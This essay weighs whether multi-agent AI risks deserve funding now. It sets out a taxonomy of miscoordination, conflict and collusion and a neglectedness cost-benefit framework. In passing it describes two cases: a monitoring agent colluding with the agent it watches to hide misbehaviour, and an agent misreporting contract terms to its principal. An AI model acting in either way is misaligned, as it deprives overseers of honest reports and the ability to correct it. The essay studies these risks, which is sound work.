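# Whether to Prioritise Multi-Agent AI Risks Now: The Neglectedness Argument and Its Limits

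## What multi-agent AI risks are, and what it means to prioritise them

Multi-agent AI risks are harms that arise, or become much worse, because several AI agents interact. Two sellers' pricing programs may settle on high prices though nobody told them to. Two self-driving cars may each follow sensible rules and still block the same ambulance. Testing either program or either car alone would not reveal the problem. AI safety researchers disagree about whether these risks deserve more money and people now, or those resources would do more good elsewhere.

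### Agents and principals

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools, with little human direction. A tool is anything that lets the system do more than produce text, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) distinguishes what an agent can access from how autonomously it works. An agent's tools determine what it can access. For example, ChatGPT can open a user's Google Drive only if the user enables a tool for doing so. Autonomy is the ability to continue without follow-up prompts, and it depends on how someone has configured the system. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) treats autonomy as a matter of degree and as one of four core properties of agents, along with efficacy, goal complexity and generality.

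There is no sharp line between an agent and an ordinary program, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. Their report, which the Cooperative AI Foundation published in February 2025 with 44 authors, is the main attempt so far to map multi-agent AI risks, and its vocabulary has spread. They use "principal" for the person, group or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts.

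A multi-agent system is a set of agents whose actions affect one another. Engineers often use the term only for agents that work together, but that leaves out agents with conflicting goals, and some of the more worrying cases involve such agents.

### One principal or several

A single-principal system is a group of agents that one actor runs. An everyday example is the research feature of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. When a user asks a question, a lead agent draws up a plan, starts several subagents that search at the same time, and combines their findings. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes how early versions went wrong. Some started 50 subagents for a simple query. When the lead agent gave only a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work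 on current supply chains. The engineers responded by having the lead agent give each subagent an objective and clear task boundaries. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a similar feature for programmers, in which a team of coding agents share tasks and message each other. It is experimental and off by default.

In a multi-principal system, agents acting for different parties interact on shared infrastructure. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is an everyday example. For one week in December 2025, 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to trade, the company gave each agent $100 to spend, and after that no human intervened. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

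The company ran three more copies of the market for study, and in two of the four markets it randomly assigned people a stronger or weaker model. For the same item, sellers with the stronger model got $2.68 more on average and buyers with it paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. People rated the fairness of their deals almost identically whichever model represented them. This was a pilot among volunteer colleagues, with every agent running on one company's models, so it was a mild version of a market. But buyers and sellers still wanted different things, and neither controlled the other's agent.

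That difference matters at almost every step of the argument. When one principal runs all the agents, the party that suffers from a failure can usually also repair it, as Anthropic did when it watched its subagents work and rewrote their instructions. A participant in the office market could not rewrite the other side's agent, and probably did not know that she had anything to complain about. A remedy would have to come from the marketplace's operator, shared protocols, or law. Hammond and colleagues point out that a fix that relies on all agents using the same learning algorithm, or on changing their objectives, will probably not help when self-interested firms develop the agents independently.

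Evidence from one setting does not always apply to the other, either. A company that gets its own coding agents to cooperate has shown little about how rival sellers' agents will treat each other. Most of today's experience comes from the easier setting. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a joint funding call of June 2026, most current cases are teams under one principal, while systems with many principals are only beginning to emerge.

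### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify multi-agent failures by whether the agents have the same goals and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that have the same goal. Agents share a goal in this sense only if they win or lose as a team, so two agents that both want a prize only one can win do not qualify. To show that a shared goal is not enough to prevent failure, researchers took two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and trained one on American driving rules, under which cars pull right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, under which they pull left. In a simulation of a two-lane road, an ambulance came up from behind and each model chose a move. The pair blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

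The result was nearly guaranteed, because the experimenters taught the models opposite conventions and made them act without first agreeing on one. The authors also warn that the test may not reflect real driving. It is still useful because it isolates a failure caused by pairing the models, each of which followed the convention it had learned. The authors expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating, except where decisions take a split second or communication requires too many resources.

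They use "conflict" to cover any case where agents with different but partly overlapping goals reach one outcome when another would have left at least one of them better off and none worse off. War and overfishing both fit this definition. Their low-stakes example is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its owner can decide later and cancel the rest. This is a thought experiment, with no documented cases. Each diner gains a little by doing it, but if many do, the restaurants look full while tables stand empty. People don't do this now partly because phoning twenty restaurants is tedious, and an agent removes that obstacle.

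Collusion is cooperation between AI systems where people do not want it, such as between competitors in a market. Adaptive pricing algorithms spread through German petrol stations from 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite Assad and others (2020), who found that adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% in non-monopoly markets. Such algorithms can learn that a high price is profitable as long as the rival's price stays high too, even if no developer intended this. The evidence is indirect, because the economists observed higher margins and inferred collusion from them. The algorithms were also much simpler than AI agents as defined above. Still, this is the only one of the three cases in which real customers paid more.

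More capable agents should coordinate better on a goal they share. But conflict and collusion result from agents' incentives, and Hammond and colleagues think that more capable agents may make those outcomes worse.

They list seven risk factors behind these failures: information asymmetries (one agent knows what another does not), network effects (a small change in how agents connect alters the whole group's behaviour), selection pressures (training or competition favours bad conduct), destabilising dynamics (agents adapt to each other in runaway loops), difficulties of commitment and trust, emergent agency (a group acquires goals or abilities that no member has) and multi-agent security (new openings for attack). The factors overlap, and any of them can contribute to more than one kind of failure.

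### When a risk is distinctly multi-agent

If an accident in a system with many agents would have caused essentially the same harm had each agent acted alone, it is an ordinary single-agent problem, and Hammond and colleagues leave it out of their scope. For example, a coding agent can delete its owner's database with or without teammates.

Suppose instead that every agent did just what its principal wanted. Alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its principal or developer intends, cannot remove any harm that remains. The restaurant bookings are one example, since every assistant obeys its owner. The petrol prices are another, since the station owners are satisfied with their margins and the motorists who pay are not principals of any of the agents. Hammond and colleagues go further, arguing that even capable, aligned agents with very similar objectives can together produce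 disastrous outcomes.

The two suppositions can give different answers. For example, a company might use one agent to monitor another, and the two might collude to hide misbehaviour. The harm requires both agents, so it is multi-agent. But it would not occur if both did what the company wanted, so fully successful alignment would prevent it. Hammond and colleagues reasonably count such cases as multi-agent risks, but these cases give much weaker support to the claim that alignment is insufficient. The strongest support comes from harms that would disappear if the agents acted alone but would persist if all of them obeyed.

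Some cases are hard to classify. A greedy assistant is a nuisance if one diner has it and a problem if a whole city does, so the harm is a matter of degree. The weaker agents in the office market did nothing their owners had forbidden, and it is debatable whether losing a few dollars is a harm or just part of bargaining. The choice of boundary affects the later calculations, because a wide definition makes the problem look both larger and less neglected.

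### What it means to prioritise

Prioritising multi-agent risks here means directing the next dollar or researcher to them. It does not require believing that they are the largest danger from AI. Someone may think that a single misaligned system is the greater threat and still conclude that one more person would achieve more on multi-agent problems, because so many people already work on single-system misalignment. The relevant measure is marginal value, the good that the next unit of effort does, rather than the average value of effort or the size of the problem.

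Marginal value is hard to estimate directly, so many people who set priorities in philanthropy break it into three parts. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from an organisation that advises people on careers, gives a standard version:

- Importance (80,000 Hours calls it scale) is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. By its figures cancer causes 8% of the world's ill health and malaria 2.7%, so cancer is the more important of the two.
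- Tractability (its word is solvability) is how much of the problem a given proportional increase in resources would solve, for instance a doubling. Ageing is enormous in scale and few institutes work on its causes, but many scientists think it very hard to solve, and that counts heavily against it.
- Neglectedness is how few resources the problem already gets. A million dollars doubles a field that has one million and barely registers in a field that has a billion. Mass immunisation of children works extremely well, but governments and large foundations already fund it, so a new donor may do more good elsewhere.

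None of these settles the matter alone. 80,000 Hours adds that neglect is a good sign only if others neglect the problem for bad reasons, and that much useful work can happen indirectly, through firms or researchers aiming at something else. It also insists on using the same definition of the problem throughout. Anyone who counts every accident among AI agents when judging importance, but only the few specialists when judging neglectedness, will overrate the problem.

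### The dispute

People who favour doing more work now argue that research has fallen behind deployment. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, write that safety research has mostly dealt with individual systems. Hammond and colleagues attribute the gap partly to how rare multi-agent systems have been and partly to the unsolved problems of single agents. They expect large numbers of interacting agents to become the norm soon, and want methods for testing and controlling them before that happens. Sceptics argue first that few of these risks have been observed. Hammond and colleagues themselves wrote in early 2025 that most had not yet emerged, though that was before OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Sceptics add that alignment research may remove many of the harms, and that companies have their own reasons to sell agents that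 work well together. The Cooperative AI Foundation partly agrees about markets, expecting them to address some of the problems but leave others unsolved.

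## The neglectedness argument, step by step

Before today's kind of AI agents existed, researchers were already arguing for the study of conflict between AI systems. At first they stressed how much damage such conflict could do. Later arguments put more emphasis on how neglected the problem was, and the case for working on it now depends heavily on that neglect.

### Early statements

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) sets out a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which tries to prevent futures containing vast amounts of suffering. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Clifton worried that such systems, or the people using them, would bargain badly with each other, and that the losses might grow massively as the parties became more powerful.

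An example in the agenda, from the political scientist Robert Powell, illustrates what bargaining badly means. Two countries want a territory that they cannot divide. If, to use invented numbers, the territory is worth 100 to either country, the stronger one has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side loses 20 from the fighting itself, then war is worth 40 to the stronger country (60% of 100, minus 20) and 20 to the weaker one. If both trusted the same war simulator, they could let one simulated war decide who gets the territory. Their expected payoffs would rise to 60 and 40, because they would avoid the losses from fighting.

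The loser may not honour the result, and each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength beforehand. AI might ease these difficulties, since machines that can inspect each other's workings might make promises that humans cannot, but it might also worsen them if those machines make threats that they cannot withdraw.

Clifton argued from importance, holding that the possible consequences were reason enough to start work despite great uncertainty about when such AI would arrive. The Center on Long-Term Risk added the claim of neglect in a December 2019 preface, which called conflict one of the most important, tractable and neglected sources of suffering on a cosmic scale. A reviewer for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, replied in the comments. The reviewer agreed that the agenda dealt with neglected problems, but expected other technical safety research to do more good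 unless preventing suffering outweighs nearly everything else. The reviewer thought an AI that simply does not care about people was both more likely and easier to tackle. *CLR's work on multi-agent systems*, a later post from the Center, argued that more cooperative AI is valuable to everybody who wants to shape the long-run future. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer the reviewer's objection, because work can be valuable to everybody without being the best use of the next researcher's time.

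In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) made a version of the argument that does not depend on catastrophe. They proposed a research field to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They described alignment as a "vertical" problem, in which a machine should carry out a human's orders, and cooperation as a "horizontal" one, in which the preferences of several principals all count. The proposed field takes those preferences as given and studies how the parties can bargain, trust each other and keep promises. Dafoe and colleagues think alignment research gives these questions too little priority. The paper led to the creation of a $15 million foundation, according to GovAI's web page about it.

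Lewis Hammond, lead author of Hammond et al. (2025), condensed the argument into three claims in a talk while the report was in preparation. He said that advanced multi-agent systems were coming soon, including in high-stakes situations, that they pose qualitatively different risks from single agents, and that too little work was under way although there were many ways to make progress. The talk probably dates from late 2023, since he mentioned that the British government was setting up its AI Safety Institute. Hammond was research director of the Cooperative AI Foundation and used the talk to advertise its grants, so he had both expertise and an interest in persuading people.

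### The four premises

Hammond's last claim combines two ideas, that little work is happening and that more would help. Separating them gives an argument with four premises:

1. AI agents that interact with each other will become common.
2. Their interactions will cause harms that work on single agents does not cover.
3. Few people work on those harms.
4. Useful work on them is possible now.

Hammond and colleagues attribute the spread of interacting agents mainly to competition. A firm whose agents act and adapt by themselves has an advantage over one that keeps a human in the loop, and as more firms adopt such agents, the agents interact more often. Copying is also cheap, so a developer can spread the cost of training one model over millions of instances.

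Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind make a bolder prediction about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that can do any task that humans can routinely do. They argue that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of narrower agents that pass work to one another, whereas most safety methods assume that one developer will build it as a single system and can then test and correct it. In their example, one agent plans a financial report, another searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth runs the analysis. The planner then combines the results into a report that none of the agents could have produced alone. Cost makes this kind of system more likely, because nobody wants to pay for the most capable model when a cheap specialist will do.

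If the paper is right, multi-agent work is much more important than it looks. No developer would have a finished AGI to test, and people might not notice when the network became generally capable. But a single model might become general first, in which case the patchwork would add little. The financial report is also a slightly misleading example, because it involves a planned team, whose builder can add safeguards. The paper's main concern is a network that nobody designed. The paper acknowledges that its proposals are for a future network, not today's, and that the network will stay sparse if agents remain expensive to deploy. The wider argument doesn't require any of this, because agents can harm people by colluding or fighting without ever adding up to a general intelligence.

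The war example supports the claim that work on single agents will miss some harms, since two countries could still go to war even if each one's agent served it faithfully. Hammond and colleagues add that errors acceptable in isolation could compound across a network. If each of 50 agents in a chain gets its step right 99% of the time, the chain succeeds only about 61% of the time. But one agent performing all 50 steps with the same accuracy would do no better. Under the report's own rule for what counts as multi-agent, compounding errors qualify only when the network adds something, such as agents copying each other's mistakes.

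The evidence that few people work on these harms is fairly thin. Hammond and colleagues describe the risks as underappreciated and understudied, and Tomašev and colleagues write that the patchwork scenario has had far less attention than the single-system one, but these are the judgements of people who want more research. Dafoe and colleagues did collect data. They used keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" to sort papers by whether the players' interests agreed, conflicted or were mixed, and then looked at which kinds each field cited. In machine learning and reinforcement learning (training systems by trial and reward), around 10–15% of multi-agent citations were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research.

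Games of pure conflict, such as chess, are unusual because the two players have nothing to cooperate about. Of the 144 possible games in which two players each choose between two options and rank the outcomes, the vast majority contain some common interest. Machine learning researchers were therefore paying a lot of attention to an unusual type of game. But the keyword count is a rough proxy, and it measures an imbalance within one discipline rather than the total effort. Economists were already studying mixed motives, and Dafoe and colleagues trace computer models of interacting agents back to the 1970s. Whether the field is neglected depends a good deal on how much of that older work applies to AI agents.

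Hammond and colleagues propose steps people could take now, which are testing models together as well as in isolation, developing secure protocols for interacting agents, and learning from how regulators handle automated trading. These ideas are sensible, but a list of proposals is weaker evidence of tractability than a record of successes. Dafoe and colleagues report that progress in some areas of multi-agent research had been slow because the problems are inherently complex, though they hoped that recent advances in machine learning would help.

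Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow yet, because many trivial problems also have few people working on them. To compare multi-agent risks with another use of the same money, one needs to know how important, how tractable and how neglected each problem is, and how those quantities combine.

### From three criteria to good per dollar

Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, created the standard framework, and 80,000 Hours developed it further. Their quantitative version writes the three criteria as ratios:

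- Importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- Tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- Neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying the three ratios gives good done per extra dollar, because "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources" each appear in one numerator and one denominator, and cancel. Suppose that solving 1% of a problem does 10 units of good, that a 1% increase in resources solves 0.05% of it, and that the field spends $10 million a year. An extra $100,000 is then a 1% increase, which solves 0.05% of the problem and does half a unit of good.

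The terms cancel by definition. A rule about neglected problems also requires an assumption about how returns diminish, usually that they are logarithmic. Each doubling of spending then solves the same additional share of the problem, so going from $10 million to $20 million achieves as much as going from $200 million to $400 million.

Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of spending often adds roughly the same expected benefit. If solving the problem might take anywhere from one million dollars to one billion, each doubling has a similar chance of being the one that succeeds. *Part 4* of the same series of essays (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) extended the prediction to whole fields made up of many one-off problems, and found support in data on drug approvals, industrial experience and past research.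 None of this shows that a very young field will follow the same pattern.

Write I for importance, now meaning the good of solving the whole problem, R for current spending, and T for tractability. Under logarithmic returns the share of the problem solved is T × ln(R) plus a constant, where ln is the natural logarithm. The good done is I times that share. An extra dollar therefore adds

marginal value = I × T ÷ R

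because the slope of ln(R) is 1/R. Doubling a problem's importance or tractability doubles the value of the next dollar, and doubling what others already spend halves it.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Problem A has an importance of 10 and gets $200 million a year. Problem B has an importance of 1 and gets $10 million a year. Tractability is the same for both, so the comparison depends only on importance divided by annual spending in millions of dollars.

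| Assumption about B | A's next dollar | B's next dollar | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 10 ÷ 200 = 0.05 | 1 ÷ 10 = 0.1 | B does twice as much |
| B is half as important | 0.05 | 0.5 ÷ 10 = 0.05 | Equal |
| B gets $20 million | 0.05 | 1 ÷ 20 = 0.05 | Equal |
| B gets $40 million once related security work counts | 0.05 | 1 ÷ 40 = 0.025 | A does twice as much |

B is a tenth as important as A, yet the next dollar is better spent on B, which illustrates the neglectedness argument. But nobody can measure the importance of a future risk to within a factor of two, and an error that large is enough to remove B's advantage.

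80,000 Hours would not put much trust in B's lead either. Two points on its scale for scoring problems represent a factor of ten, so a twofold lead is worth 0.6 of a point. It treats a gap of three points or less as a close call and is reasonably confident in a ranking only when the gap reaches four points, a factor of a hundred.

The security row is the most relevant to multi-agent risks, because work that reduces them is often labelled as something else. A company that protects its agents from malicious web pages may also be protecting them from malicious agents. 80,000 Hours usually leaves such indirect work out of its spending figure and lowers tractability instead. If $30 million of security work already helps reduce multi-agent risks, doubling the $10 million of dedicated spending raises the total only from $40 million to $50 million, and solves about a third as much of the problem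 as doubling the full $40 million would. Including the security work in the spending figure is also fine and gives roughly the same answer, but doing this and lowering tractability would count that work against B twice.

It would be equally unfair to count the security budget without counting the other harms it addresses. If the extra $30 million also addresses harms worth another 3 units, B's importance rises to 4 and the value of its next dollar is 4 ÷ 40, which brings it back to 0.1. A needs the same check, since it surely has indirect work too.

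The shape of the returns curve can matter more than any of these adjustments. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Coefficient Giving treats returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 used a flatter curve for GiveWell, which recommends global health charities. On that curve, marginal value is inversely proportional to spending raised to the power 0.375, compared with a power of 1 on the logarithmic curve. If both problems in the original example followed the flatter curve, with all else equal, A's next dollar would do more than three times as much as B's. B's would do more only if the power were above about 0.77. There is no particular reason to think that returns to research on AI agents resemble returns to global health charities, but there isn't much evidence that they are exactly logarithmic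 either.

### What the rarity of multi-agent systems shows

Hammond and colleagues attribute the lack of attention partly to the rarity of multi-agent systems, which could well explain a blind spot. Researchers tend to test the systems they have, and if most of those work alone, problems that arise in groups will get little attention however serious they are. If agents are about to become common, the current distribution of researchers reflects the past and ought to change.

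The rarity of multi-agent systems is also weak evidence that the risk is low. Fewer interactions mean fewer chances for harm, and perhaps agents stay rare because people find little use for them or don't trust them with anything important. But a clean record from a few systems is little evidence that many more would be safe. If 1,000 independent interactions had passed without a serious failure, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000, which would mean 3,000 failures a day at a million daily interactions. The existing record was also not a fair sample, because the systems Hammond and colleagues had in mind included automated warehouses, where the operator controls nearly everything and the most severe risks don't arise.

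The rarity of multi-agent deployments complicates the argument because it also makes the risks less tractable. Without rival firms' agents to observe, researchers studying how they interact have to fall back on theory and simulation. Clifton accepted that, given the uncertainty about future systems, he had to discuss cooperation failures in fairly abstract terms. Hammond and colleagues recommend more open-ended simulations and studies of how well these match real deployments, but such studies require deployments to compare with.

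The lack of real systems therefore lowers R in the formula, which makes the next dollar look more valuable, and may also lower T, which makes it look less valuable. If it halves both, the two effects cancel. Anyone who cites the rarity of these systems as the reason for neglect should also estimate how much that rarity holds back the research. Most early statements of the argument don't include such an estimate.

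### What follows if single agents remain unsolved

The other reason Hammond and colleagues give for the lack of attention is that researchers have not yet made even one advanced AI system reliably safe, and multi-agent settings are strictly more complex. This explains why people work on single agents first, but on its face it is also a reason for them to continue. If a large group of researchers has not solved the simpler problem, a small group seems unlikely to make easy progress on a harder version.

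Dafoe and colleagues suggest that games of pure conflict attracted so much of the research counted in the citation figures because they are unusually tractable. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a computer can efficiently find the best strategy, which guarantees a minimum expected payoff against any opponent. Games with mixed motives lack these advantages, and researchers may have avoided them because they are hard.

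However, a harder setting does not make every task within it harder. Traffic law prevents collisions without making drivers unselfish, and a city can introduce it without understanding how drivers think. Similarly, a regulator could look for collusion in market prices, or firms could agree on how agents identify themselves, without solving alignment. Dafoe and colleagues define their field as taking agents' preferences as given, so much of it does not depend on whether those preferences are the right ones.

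Some multi-agent remedies will still depend on progress with single agents. A contract between two companies, for example, is less useful if one company's agent misreports the terms to its own principal. Judging tractability separately for each remedy would therefore be more useful than assigning one figure to multi-agent safety as a whole. Rules for markets and identification look feasible now, while a method for predicting the goals of a large population of agents may have to wait.

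### Criticisms of neglectedness as a guide

Many of the doubts about the argument apply to neglectedness in general. *Evaluation Frameworks*, an essay on choosing causes, describes the three criteria as a proxy for the true effect of an extra dollar, and warns that the proxy does not always match it. Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, makes a related point about the way the units cancel. With idealised definitions the product of the factors equals expected value, but the factors are then no longer a rule of thumb, because anyone who could fill in every term exactly would already know the answer. People probably don't apply the factors that way, and the algebra doesn't support a judgement based on a general impression that a field is small. Oesterheld later co-authored the 2025 report on multi-agent risks, so it is evidently possible to doubt the criterion and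 still think the field worthwhile.

Neglect may be a sign that a problem is not worth much effort. If many capable people have considered it and chosen other work, they may know something a newcomer doesn't. 80,000 Hours suggests checking for other explanations, such as the topic being new or lying between two disciplines, since academia tends to neglect such topics. Multi-agent risk fits this description well because it draws on computer science, economics, law and security, but this does not fully explain its neglect. The Alignment Newsletter's reviewer had read the agenda and agreed that the problem was neglected, but still preferred other work. That was a considered judgement about importance and tractability, and the small number of people working on the problem does not rebut it.

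*Formalizing the cause prioritization framework* draws a curve for each problem showing the value of an extra dollar at every level of spending. Existing spending determines only where a problem currently sits on its curve. If two problems had the same curve, the next dollar would do more good on the less crowded one, but a crowded problem with a much higher curve can still be the best use of that dollar. The best use also changes as money arrives. The post suggests that AI risk as a whole might have been the best cause in 2013, but less so after the funding boost from OpenAI. Similarly, a claim that multi-agent work is the best use of money is unlikely to stay true for long if people act on it.

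Very small fields raise a different problem. Taken literally, I × T ÷ R implies that the first dollar in an empty field has infinite value, which is absurd. Šimčikas (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, came to this worry through animal welfare, where he had found issues that apparently nobody was working on, such as fish bred for bait and rodents fed to pet snakes. He first counted this neglect as an advantage, but later saw it as a disadvantage too, because someone has to learn the subject, find collaborators and persuade funders before work on a new cause does any good.

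80,000 Hours thinks returns might increase at very small scales but isn't sure, because early work on an unexplored problem also shows whether the problem deserves more. For multi-agent risks, some of the set-up work is already done, since the field has a foundation, a research agenda and a shared vocabulary. But some of its aims may still have thresholds. For example, a protocol for honest dealing between agents could be nearly worthless until most large firms adopt it, in which case half the necessary money would buy much less than half the benefit.

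Definitions can also distort the comparison. 80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems, such as malaria, tend to score better than broad ones, such as global health. Under the logarithmic formula, narrowness alone shouldn't change the result. If problem A is divided into ten equal parts, each has an importance of 1 and spending of $20 million, so the next dollar is still worth 0.05. A part scores better than the whole only if it really is a better opportunity, or if someone has reduced the spending figure without reducing the importance to match. That mistake is easy to make with a label as loose as "multi-agent risk".

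The premises are also in tension, because if interacting agents are about to become common, companies, governments and universities will probably start studying them without encouragement from philanthropists. 80,000 Hours recommends considering where resources will go in future as well as where they are today, and by that standard the field may be less neglected than its current budget implies. One reply, from Dafoe and colleagues, is that cooperation depends heavily on established norms, precedents and protocols, so a society that deploys its AI systems first and studies cooperation afterwards may be stuck with bad ones. A dollar spent before the conventions settle could then be worth more than many dollars spent later. This reply holds only if conventions for AI agents are hard to change once they are in use and researchers know early enough which ones to recommend.

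## The objection that the risks are speculative, and the choice between acting now and waiting

Acting before conventions for AI agents settle means relying on forecasts, which sceptics call speculative. "Speculative" can refer to several different complaints, and a sceptic who makes one may not make the others.

### What "speculative" can mean

Calling the risks speculative sometimes means that nobody has seen the harm happen. In the talk that condensed the case into three claims, Hammond admitted that few advanced multi-agent systems had appeared yet. This objection applies to the first two premises of the neglectedness argument, which are predictions that interacting agents will become common and will cause harms of their own. The objection can weaken as evidence accumulates, and it is already weaker than it was before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

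Calling a risk speculative sometimes means that nobody is sure how the harm would come about, or whether it could. That is an objection to the second premise, that these interactions will cause harms that work on single agents misses. Some harms are easy to understand even though nobody has documented them, such as AI assistants overbooking a city's restaurants. The idea of AGI as a patchwork of narrow agents is much less certain, because it depends on assumptions about cost and coordination that may prove false. Hammond also pointed out that most of these risks are not unique to AI. Economists have long studied collusion between human sellers, so the remaining uncertainty is whether AI agents will collude too, and how often.

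Calling the risks speculative can also mean that, even if the danger is real, nobody can tell whether research done today reduces it. This is an objection to the fourth premise, that useful work is possible now. Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher, gave the best-known version in 2015, when he said he did not worry about advanced AI for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. People had never set foot there, so he did not see how they could "productively worry" about it. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, read this as doubt about whether anyone can make progress, which is different from doubt about the danger. The comparison is now dated for multi-agent risks, since agents exist and people can experiment on them, but it still fits parts of the field. A researcher can check whether a new rule lowers prices in a simulated market, but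 there is no test of whether a paper on bargaining between superhuman systems has made a war less likely.

None of these complaints gives any reason to doubt the third premise, that few people work on the problem. If anything, they explain why.

Prunkl and Whittlestone argue that sorting AI research into "near-term" and "long-term" mixes up four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are and how extreme. An issue can fall anywhere on each of these scales. Algorithmic petrol pricing involves simple systems and harms people now, and the loss to each motorist is small. A protocol that firms adopt this year also involves today's AI, but its effects could last for decades. Prunkl and Whittlestone place most of their own research on the later effects of current or fairly near systems, because they think others have neglected this area. They acknowledge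 that the scales are not fully independent. Anyone who wants to work on the largest harms will usually have to accept more speculation.

When people confuse the questions, they can end up arguing about different things. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on its coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two really disagreed about how important and tractable it was to work on the problem now. Similarly, evidence that markets full of rival firms' agents are ten years off would not settle whether anyone should study them today.

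### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have developed the sceptical position in most detail. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. They expect AI to have profound but gradual effects, which institutions can shape as they adopt it.

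Some writers call a risk speculative when nobody knows whether its true level is zero and further research could settle the matter. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and more measurements then settled whether it was on course to do so. But a forecaster who gives a 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade can't make any measurement today that would settle whether it will happen.

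By this definition, Narayanan and Kapoor class catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative risk they discuss. A robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal, but its owners would then shut it down and redesign it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a system that takes orders too literally to fail small tests like this long before anyone trusts it with a large decision.

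Their argument here concerns a single misaligned system. The essay's policy chapter mentions multi-agent systems once, as an example of developers building AI organisations under their own control instead of fitting agents into existing organisations. Applying the argument to multi-agent risks therefore extends their view, with mixed results.

The protection they rely on works on one system at a time. In the ambulance experiment, each model would presumably have passed a driving test in the country whose rules it had learned. A firm can test its own agent before trusting it, but not against agents that other firms have yet to release. Companies also skip the trial stage, as the AI Futures Project, which published the forecast *AI 2027*, argues in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The reply gives the example of a chatbot that called itself "Mecha-Hitler" in public after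 its developers told it to avoid political correctness.

Collusion and conflict also resemble the risks that Narayanan and Kapoor do take seriously. They think that if AI is a normal technology, the most important harms to address are the large social ones that arise when people and organisations use it for their own ends. They point to social media, where competition from TikTok pushed other companies to rely more on recommendation algorithms. Regulators were slow to act, and harm was hard to trace to any one product. A pricing agent that serves its owner at the customers' expense is closer to this example than to a robot that steals paperclips. Someone who accepts their view could therefore dismiss the patchwork scenario and still want more research on markets of agents.

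Their objection to putting numbers on AI risk is a bigger problem for the neglectedness argument. They hold that a sound probability comes either from a record of similar events, as when insurers estimate the risk of car accidents, or from a precise model, as in poker. AI risk has neither, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The importance of a future harm depends on how likely it is, so if nobody can estimate that reliably, the formula for the value of the next dollar cannot give a reliable answer.

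In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor discuss the predictions that Daniel Kokotajlo, later one of the writers of *AI 2027*, made in 2021 about how AI would develop up to 2026. They call his technical predictions "eerily accurate", but his predictions about social effects were mostly wrong even in direction, as he has conceded. They also note that widely predicted election manipulation had not happened, while the popularity of AI companions surprised most observers. Multi-agent harms depend on which firms deploy agents, for what purpose and against whom, so forecasting them is more like forecasting social effects than technical progress. This is a good reason to distrust detailed forecasts about economies of agents, including reassuring ones.

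Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to fund more research, monitor how people use AI and require companies to report failures, because they think society can reduce its uncertainty even if it cannot remove it. Their broader policy is resilience, which means preparing to limit damage whatever form it takes. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), which doesn't discuss multi-agent risks, they argue that restrictions based on harms nobody has yet demonstrated need a stronger justification than those based on demonstrated harms. Their argument would count against a law banning agents from trading until someone proves it safe, but hardly at all against paying economists to find out whether trading agents collude, because a research grant restricts nobody.

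### Whether uncertainty is a reason to do nothing

The AI Futures Project objects that the category of speculative risk is incoherent. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, a quarter of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and a quarter were above 40%. Somebody with perfect foresight would put the chance of either nuclear war or an AI catastrophe at 0% or 100%. These points show that the line between speculative risks and other risks is blurry. There is still a practical difference between questions that research can settle soon and those it can't, but for a funder this favours paying for the research, just as astronomers had good reason to use telescope time on the asteroid YR4.

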